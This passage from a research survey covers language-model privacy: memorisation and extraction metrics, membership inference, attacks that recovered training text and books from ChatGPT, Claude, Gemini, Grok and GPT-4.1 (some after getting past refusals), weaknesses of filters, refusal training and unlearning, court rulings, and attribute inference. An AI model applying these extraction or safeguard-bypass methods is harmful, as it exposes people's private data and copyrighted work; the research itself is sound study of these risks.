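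1 / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is smaller for groups whose gradients are clipped more. The feature-to-noise ratio compares the strength of a group's feature with the noise that DP-SGD adds. If a group's share of the data halves, this part of the bound doubles. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected loss that rises as a group's share shrinks, so the effect is not just due to a loose bound.

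In one of the paper's simulations, the largest group made up 44% of the data and had a feature of strength 4, while the smallest made up 11% and had a feature of strength 0.5. By the formula, the privacy term is about 13 times larger for the smallest group. It would be 32 times larger if clipping affected both groups equally, but the smallest group's weak features produce shorter gradients, which are clipped less. Clipping has the opposite effect in the 95-and-5 example, because it hurts whichever group has the longer gradients. Having few examples is a disadvantage in both cases. In training, the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased.

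A common remedy is to pre-train on public data without privacy and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. Xu and Chen proved that pre-training helps less as the public and private data become less alike, and that it can do harm if they differ enough. They tested this by rotating the private images. A network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91% with unrotated images and 37% when the private images were rotated by 67.5 degrees. If the same holds for text, people whose dialect or language is scarce in public data would gain the least from public pre-training.

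That remains a conjecture, because the proofs cover only two-layer networks trained on two classes, with batches that are a fixed fraction of the dataset. Xu and Chen leave transformers, the design behind today's language models, to future work. They also cite Shi and colleagues (2026), whose analysis shows that privacy noise can improve two-layer networks when the data have very many dimensions.

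## Experiments on recovering training text from open models

Training with differential privacy provably limits what a model can leak, but developers train nearly all language models without it, so researchers learn what these models leak by attacking them. The cleanest experiments use models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and training data that the researcher knows or has chosen. Without knowing the training data, the researcher cannot check whether a passage in the output came from it.

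### How researchers measure extraction

Most studies use the same test as VaultGemma's developers, counting a passage as extractable if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. The most common version uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 50 tokens come to about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence.

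Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, and it misses a lot because chatbots usually pick tokens at random, so they can produce a passage that isn't the most likely output. The probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and one run of the model is enough to compute it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 1 model with 13 billion weights. The model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact ending, but the passage failed the greedy test because a slightly different ending had a 14.8% chance.

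If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a passage on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1000) and a 95% chance in 3,000. Cooper and colleagues use 0.001 as the minimum for calling a passage extractable. This threshold is demanding for a 50-token ending, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least about 0.87.

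An exact match is also too strict, since a passage with one comma out of place reveals just as much. Near-verbatim measures allow a few edits, typically up to five tokens in 50. But more than a trillion strings differ from a given ending in two tokens or fewer, too many to add up their probabilities directly. Cooper and colleagues instead keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that fall within five edits of the original. This gives a lower bound and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by plain sampling can take 100,000 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 72%, five times the probability of the exact text.

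The choice of measure matters a great deal. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on:

| Share of passages extractable | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the highest of the four measures is four times the lowest. On Wikipedia text written after the model's training, all four stayed near zero.

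### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In an early attack in 2020, researchers searched the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 and identified only about 600 memorised examples from its 40 gigabytes of training text. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues showed that this greatly understated the problem. They studied the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion weights and were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes. By prompting the models with the training text itself, they estimated that the largest had memorised at least 1% of it.

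Larger models memorised more, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that could be extracted. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues filled the sample with repeated passages to study the trends. In a random sample of the Pile, with the longest prompts, the largest model completed 7% of passages and the smallest 4%.

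A better model might complete more passages because it is better at guessing. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Guessing therefore accounted for only a small part of the result.

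Model size predicts memorisation well only when the training data stay the same. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates. The OPT model with 66 billion weights memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful preparation of the data or to the difference in datasets.

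Repetition has a particularly steep effect on how often models reproduce training text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often training sequences appeared in text that models generated freely. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Sequences that occurred once very rarely appeared.

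This seems at odds with Feldman's argument that accurate learning requires memorising examples that occur only once, but he was writing about labels. Reproducing 50 tokens in order is much harder than recalling a label, so a model may have learned something from a document without being able to reproduce it word for word.

### Removing duplicates

The effect of repetition suggests removing duplicates from training data, since web data contain many copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence, an advertisement for wedding designs, 61,036 times in C4, a standard collection of web pages. They wrote one tool that removes any string of at least 50 tokens that already occurs elsewhere, and another that removes whole documents that nearly match another.

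Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights: one on the original data, one on a version with similar documents removed, and one on a version with repeated strings removed. They then generated text from each model without a prompt. For the model trained on the original data, 1.9% of the tokens belonged to 50-token strings copied from the training set. The share was 0.19% with similar documents removed and 0.14% with repeated strings removed. Training on the smaller, cleaned datasets took less computation, and the resulting models were no worse at predicting new text. Kandpal and colleagues tested the model trained without repeated strings and found that it produced about one-twentieth as much training text as the original.

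Deduplication has fewer drawbacks than most privacy measures, but it does not guarantee privacy. Carlini and colleagues found that it cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, but did not help for those that had occurred more than about 100 times. They suspected that deduplication always misses some near-copies. It can also miss facts repeated in different wording. If a home address appears on 40 pages in 40 different sentences, a tool that removes only repeated passages of at least 50 tokens will keep every copy, because the address is much shorter than that. Deduplication also cannot remove a password that appears only once. Lee and colleagues say that such data should never be in a training set.

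### Comparing with text the model never saw

Some later studies omitted the kind of check that was done informally for GPT-2. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell memorisation from good guessing without running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. One earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given quotation, and counted success as evidence of memorisation. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also got it to work on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model, Llama 2, had finished training.

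An experiment with OLMo 2 compared how often the model reproduced Wikipedia passages from its training data and passages from entries dated after its training ended. The experiment used 5,000 of each and gave the model the first 50 tokens of every passage. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, and the false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. When it had to produce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single false positive turned out to be text that was in the training data.

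Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Compute the probability of the correct ending for every unseen passage.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 0.1%. With 5,000 unseen passages, the threshold is then the fifth-highest of their probabilities.
3. Call a training passage memorised only if the probability of its ending is above the threshold.

At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the test detected memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token endings and 1.06% of those with 10-token endings. The 10-token endings had seemed ten times as extractable as the 50-token ones under greedy decoding, but they gave weaker evidence of memorisation once the test accounted for guessing.

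This weakens findings that rest on short matches without a comparison. Cooper and colleagues name studies led by Chang, Karamolegkou and Wei, among others. The 50-token results of Carlini and colleagues still hold, because the endings were long and GPT-2 provided a baseline. Cooper and colleagues also reject the opposite claim, that extraction is weak evidence of memorisation because models can produce text that was not in their training data. This ability shows only that a test needs a baseline, and long passages often exceed it by many orders of magnitude.

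Their criticism is especially relevant to privacy because most personal information is short. But length is only a rough guide to how predictable a string is, and reproducing a predictable string is weaker evidence of memorisation. A ten-digit phone number is hard to guess, so producing the right one after somebody's name is strong evidence. Producing an email address made of a first name, a last name and an employer's domain is very weak evidence because the address is easy to guess.

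The comparison is reliable only if the texts are well matched. Wikipedia entries from 2024 may cover less familiar subjects than older ones, which would make them harder to guess and set the baseline too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is a best effort.

They also distinguish what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract from it. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, they compared books in the training data with later books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the thresholds for counting a passage as memorised were so low that some of these passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with a few edits allowed.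 Another book in the training data, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorisation.

### Membership inference at scale

The strongest membership inference attacks need many reference models, which are copies of the target trained on different samples of data. About half of the samples include the text in question. The attacker measures each copy's loss on that text and checks whether the target's loss looks more like those of copies trained with the text or those of copies trained without it.

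Training so many copies of a large model is very expensive, so earlier studies used weaker attacks or tiny models. Some reported good results, but their training examples were older than their comparison documents, so the attack could succeed by telling old text from new. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues avoided this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by choosing the training examples at random. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million documents each, and used 128 reference models per attack.

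They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random example from outside the training set. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When the models trained in the usual way, seeing each document once, the AUC never reached 0.7:

| Weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
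| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues found that vulnerability did not rise steadily with model size, unlike extraction in the GPT-Neo models. One difference is that they gave larger models proportionally more data, whereas all the GPT-Neo models shared one dataset. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, they reported very different results.

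Training on documents more than once clearly raised the AUC. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. The same design had an AUC of 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which kept the total amount of text the same. Hospitals and companies that fine-tune a model on a small set of records often make several passes through them.

An AUC below 0.7 is an average, and some examples can be much easier to identify. Documents the model saw late in training, for example, tended to be more exposed. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could infer its membership, so a developer who tests for one kind of leak learns little about the other. A real attacker could rarely afford 128 copies of a commercial model, so the results are better evidence of how much a model leaks than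 of what criminals are likely to achieve.

### Fine-tuned and diffusion language models

Fine-tuning data are often more sensitive than web pages, and the model trains on them more times. In the thesis *AI Safety*, Savine (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on reports of side effects from medicines, using a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Larger matrices led to more memorisation, though the effect levelled off. Memorisation also depended on which part of the model the matrices adjusted.

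How much a fine-tuned model leaks also depends on how it generates text. Most language models work from left to right, but diffusion language models start from a passage with some or all of its tokens blanked out and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of each type, both with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data with the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails, which a US regulator released while investigating the energy company.

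Luo and colleagues took 3,000 passages that led up to an email address and had each model continue them. They counted an address as extractable if it had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts, which requires a probability of about 7 in 100,000 per attempt. By this measure, 213 addresses were extractable from the ordinary model and 16 from the diffusion model. As a check, they applied the measure to emails from another collection that the models had not seen, and the probabilities were consistently lower. They also proved that a diffusion model is more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it fills in the blanks in smaller steps, assuming that more correct context never makes its predictions worse.

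The comparison favours the diffusion model because the test supplied only the text before each address. Wang and Asokan (2026) supplied the text on both sides in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*. In their scenario, a company trains a model on its internal documents and later has to publish them with the personal details blacked out. Somebody who has the published documents and the model can ask the model to fill in the gaps.

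Researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 Enron messages, with five passes through the data. Fine-tuning raised the share of blacked-out email addresses that LLaDA recovered from 1.4% to 40.5%, and of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. With only the preceding text, the fine-tuned model recovered 16.3% of the addresses. Llama 2, an ordinary model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text, and about 50% when the attacker also used the following text to choose among 16 guesses. Under the best attack on each, the diffusion model still leaked less than Llama 2, but the gap was much smaller than with the preceding text alone.

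Wang and Asokan then trained the fine-tuned model further on ordinary instructions and answers, as developers do when building an assistant. After this, they could recover fewer email addresses from it, but about as many phone numbers. Later training on other material is therefore not a reliable way to remove private data.

### What laboratory prompts say about ordinary users

In most of these experiments, the researcher already has the private document and prompts the model with its exact words, which ordinary users don't have. The 2.57% for OLMo 2 is the share of passages that someone could extract by supplying the 50 tokens before each, not the share of conversations in which private text appears. Carlini and colleagues note that if a passage appears only after an exact prompt of 100 tokens, an attacker will probably never extract it.

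Generating text without a prompt is closer to accidental leakage. Lee and colleagues found that 1.9% of the tokens their original model produced this way were in copied text. That figure covers all copied text, much of which they describe as fairly harmless, and they did not measure how much of it was personal. Their models also had not been trained, as chatbots are, to answer questions and refuse some requests.

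The test data are not typical either. *The Great Gatsby* exists in many editions, and the Enron emails have been public for years, so the training data may contain many copies of both. Recovery rates for such texts are probably higher than they would be for text about a private citizen who is mentioned on one web page.

### Leakage after training on harmless facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used questions closer to those a user might ask and found that later training on unrelated facts can make memorised data easier to reach. They began with three released assistants that had memorised some Enron email addresses but seldom revealed them. They asked each assistant for the addresses of 200 named people, excluding any address that followed an obvious pattern such as first name and last name.

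They then trained the assistants by reinforcement learning. The assistant tries to answer a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The 1,052 questions concerned obscure facts from Wikipedia, and none of them involved an email address. Afterwards, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for the Enron addresses again:

| Model | Addresses recalled, of 200, before | After | Real addresses listed without names, before | After |
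|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The models had seen no new addresses, so the training seems to have made old ones easier to retrieve. Zhang and Mireshghallah considered two other explanations. The models might have become more willing to invent addresses, but they never produced any of 100 made-up ones, and the share of DeepSeek's listed addresses that were genuine stayed at 82%. The models might have become less likely to refuse. Qwen3.5's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 7.3%, which could explain part of its gain, but DeepSeek's stayed at 8.8% while its recall more than doubled.

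The evidence has some weak points. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model at the stage of training where its recall was highest, which exaggerates the gains somewhat. The made-up addresses combined fragments of names with numbers, so they were probably harder to guess than real ones and do not fully meet the standard Cooper and colleagues set. The training questions were also closer to the test than the word "harmless" suggests. One asked for a named person's date of birth, and the test also measured recall of facts about named people. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only exact Enron addresses and make no claim about other populations or languages.

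If the result holds more widely, a developer cannot rely on a single test for leaks, because any customer who fine-tunes the model may change what it reveals. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so the usual pre-release checks would not have caught the change. A differential privacy guarantee from pre-training would still hold after fine-tuning, but if its privacy budget is set per sequence, it gives almost no protection to someone whose work address appears in hundreds of messages.

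## Training text recovered from commercial systems, and their safeguards

Most people use language models through products such as ChatGPT. The companies that make these products keep the weights and training data secret, train the model to behave as an assistant, and often add filters that check prompts and replies. Outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. This makes it harder to recover training text than with an open model, and harder to prove that a reply contains any.

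### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, had no direct proof that the model's output came from its training data, so they collected 9 terabytes of public web text that probably overlapped with what OpenAI had used. They searched this collection for every 50-token string in the model's output. To choose that length, they looked at news articles written after the large web collections were made, found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens, and doubled the figure. They also checked 494 outputs by hand and found 150 somewhere on the web but only 70 in their own collection, so the search missed a good deal.

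ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) looked very private under ordinary prompting. Only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to strings copied from training data, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. Nasr and colleagues then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and produce copied text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, computer code and contact details from email signatures.

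They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained details that matched the web collection. When an output contained apparent personal information, the information was real 85.8% of the time. These rates come from an attack, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users saw such details. The method could confirm only details already on the public web.

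The same study showed that a standard test for memorised text can be badly misleading. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all of them before, while its sibling model completed 75%. A developer relying on this test would have thought ChatGPT had memorised almost no text, when it was the least private model in the study.

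Prompting with exact training text can also overstate how much a real attacker could extract. Nasr and colleagues prompted the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo model, whose training data are public, with only short snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. They recovered 35% of the test-set passages that researchers had extracted by supplying the exact preceding text. An attacker without the private document can therefore extract less, but still a non-negligible share.

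Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, most of which the open-weight Llama 3.1 had memorised heavily. Eleven of the thirteen were still under US copyright. They gave each model a few words from a book's opening and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end, or they hit a fixed limit on requests. Gemini and Grok complied from the start, but the researchers first had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

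Their score, near-verbatim recall (nv-recall), is the share of the book that the model reproduced in long passages and in the right order. A program works it out as follows:

1. Find every stretch of words that the book and the output share, in the same order.
2. Join stretches separated by no more than two words, and discard any that are still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining stretches if they are separated by no more than ten words, and discard any shorter than 100.
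4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

The score is strict. A model that reproduced 40 scattered passages of 90 words each would get zero. Here are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
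| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, but even Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. All four models failed at the first step on *The Duchess War* and on a novel published in July 2025, which served as a check on the method because it came out after their training had ended.

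The table does not rank the models by how much they memorise, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings for each model separately to get as much text as they could, bypassed safeguards on only two models, and mostly reported the best single run. Gemini's score for the same book varied widely when they changed two settings. GPT-4.1 scored only 4% partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so 4% is a minimum for what GPT-4.1 had memorised.

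The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. On 9 December, when the 90-day waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems.

### A dispute over fine-tuned models

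The next large test, in March 2026, used models of the same generation or older. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, as a company building a writing assistant might, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. After it, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by the paper's measure, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

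Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, called the headline figure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. He objected that the measure counts any five consecutive matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Matches that short can arise by chance, or because the summary in the prompt supplied the names and events. He also pointed out that Liu and colleagues had not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, but accepted that the long passages were genuine.

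A later version of the paper supports part of each position. It adds two controls, which put chance matches well below the reported scores, and a breakdown of coverage by match length. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in passages of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 49%, about 3% of a typical book came out in long passages. The share was far higher for a few books, including *Coraline*. GPT-4o produced 69% of it in passages of at least 50 words, which neither chance nor the summaries could plausibly explain.

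### What output filters miss

An output filter compares a reply with a store of protected text before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces the reply if the two are too similar. Google runs one on Gemini. Liu and colleagues often got an empty reply with a notice naming the book the model had been about to copy, and they think these empty replies lowered some of Gemini's scores. Filters stop some copying, but Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds of requests in a single run without triggering one.

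*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter that checks, at each step, whether the next token would complete a string from the training data, and makes the model choose a different token if so. The filter blocked every exact copy longer than a set length, but the model still revealed memorised content by producing nearly the same text with a few changes. Slightly altered prompts were enough to get this text, and sometimes the original prompts worked too.

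Filters that miss reworded text are a more serious problem for privacy than for copyright. Changing a few words in every line of a novel may spoil the copy, but "she resides at 14 Elm Road" reveals as much as "she lives at 14 Elm Road". A filter also has to be told what to protect. A company can list famous books, but it has no list of the private facts in trillions of training tokens, and making one would create a new database of sensitive information. A filter's notice that it has blocked text can also leak information, because it confirms that the company holds the text.

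A filter works only while the company controls the system around the model, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run them without the filter. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorised text is in the model itself, and that the design of the whole system determines whether users see it.

### What refusal training hides

Companies also train models to decline requests for long copyrighted passages or private details. This training changes the weights, but it seems mostly to change what the model outputs rather than what it has memorised. The 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 is a good test case because Meta released it both before and after assistant training. On the coverage measure that Cooper criticised, Liu and colleagues scored the original version at up to 92%, with copied passages of up to 2,680 words. Assistant training lowered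 the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised them again to between 50% and 80%. Short matches inflate all of these scores, but they don't easily explain why the scores fell and then rose.

Refusal training still protects against casual users, who will not fine-tune a model or spend days on prompts. It also protects against accidental copying, since ChatGPT produced little copied text under ordinary prompting. But it makes outside testing less reliable, because the researcher sees a refusal whether or not the model has memorised the text.

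### Removing data after training

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do for every request. Kearns describes a cheaper approach, in which the developer splits the training data into shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the submodel that used it. This would suit a home address that appears on one page, but it would do little for a popular novel because copies and quotations would be spread over most of the shards.

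Other methods adjust the existing model until it stops producing the material. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) that the same model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original.

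Routine compression can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding them gave the same values as rounding the original weights.

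Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Neither guarantees the other. A developer could remove every document that mentions a man's illness, and the model might still infer it from other facts about him. Differential privacy doesn't rule out such inferences either, but it gives a proven limit on what any one unit of training data can add to the model. Filters, refusal training and approximate unlearning provide no comparable limit.

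### From famous books to private facts

Books are the easiest test because they are long, famous and simple to check, but they are also heavily repeated. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, and how much of it the models reproduced. Experiments on open models showed that repetition steeply raises the chance of copying, so extracting *Harry Potter* is weak evidence that anyone could extract a phone number that appeared on a single web page.

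The recovered text is much better evidence about the safeguards. The companies had strong legal reasons to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted novels, but some of the models still did. There is no reason to expect the same refusals and filters to protect a memorised private fact more reliably. Personal information can also be repeated often. A press officer's phone number may appear at the bottom of hundreds of announcements, and an email signature may appear in every message on a public mailing list.

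A model that fails to reproduce a book may still leak a phone number, because short strings need much weaker memorisation. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of one half. It will produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but a ten-token phone number about once in 1,000. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine digits, the right number is also nine times as likely as any single wrong one, so an attacker who samples many thousands of answers could pick it out. The near-verbatim score ignores passages of fewer than 100 words, so it would not detect this leak.

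However, an attacker can rarely check a private fact the way anyone can check a chapter against the printed book. In the ChatGPT study, 85.8% of the apparent personal details were real, which suggests that it was easy at the time to guess which outputs to believe. That figure came from one model and from details already on the web, so it may not hold for rarer details.

### How courts and regulators treat memorisation

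Liu and colleagues quote statements from 2023 in which OpenAI and Google assured US copyright officials that their models contain no copies of the training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected this position in GEMA v OpenAI, a case brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its replies were copies under copyright law, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for them. OpenAI appealed.

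The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, in a case about six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that Suno must pay damages. By contrast, the High Court in London found in Getty Images v Stability AI in November 2025 that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it had trained on.

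US courts have not settled whether a model legally contains copies of its training text. In two 2025 rulings that found training on books to be fair use, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. Lemley and Cooper (*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, 2026) expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy only of works that are straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under that rule, better safeguards could change whether a model legally contains a copy, even though its weights stay the same. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the AI copyright cases.

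Privacy regulators ask whether a model is anonymous, because European data protection law does not apply to anonymous models. The data protection authority in Hamburg argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

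The Board listed evidence that a developer could offer, including how it limited personal data in the training set, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests for extraction and membership inference. The Board set no numerical threshold and required no particular method. A per-sequence ε would not be enough on its own to answer the Board's question, which is about people.

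In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that did not involve AI, that data may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people it describes. This may help developers who argue that nobody could trace the contents of their models' weights to an individual. If a model contains personal data, the people concerned can ask the company to erase it, but a filter that blocks the output leaves the data in the weights.

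## Privacy leaks that do not come from memorised training data

The legal disputes over memorisation are about what a model's weights contain. But a model that had memorised nothing could still expose private information, because it can infer facts about people from text it receives later, and an assistant built on it can pass a user's information to the wrong person. This information may never have been in the training set, so neither differentially private training nor erasing data from the weights would help.

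### Inferring a writer's traits

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could deduce personal traits from people's online comments. In one example, someone on an anonymous forum complained about a junction where they always got stuck waiting for a hook turn. Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly placed the writer there. For the main test, the researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling what they could of eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. They then gave each model the comments and asked for three guesses per trait. On the 1,066 labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. They estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and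 took 1/240 of the time.

Removing personal details from the text only partly protected the writers. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that strips out names, places, dates, ages and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the trait outright. On the labels that people had found easiest, accuracy across the traits tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, but on the hardest it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

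The "right answers" in this experiment were the researchers' own readings of the same profiles, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better answers to check against. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age bracket, gender and country. They used a 70-billion-weight Llama model to remove messages in which users stated such facts about themselves, then asked the same model to infer the facts from what remained. Their score, weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false ones:

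| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simple classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

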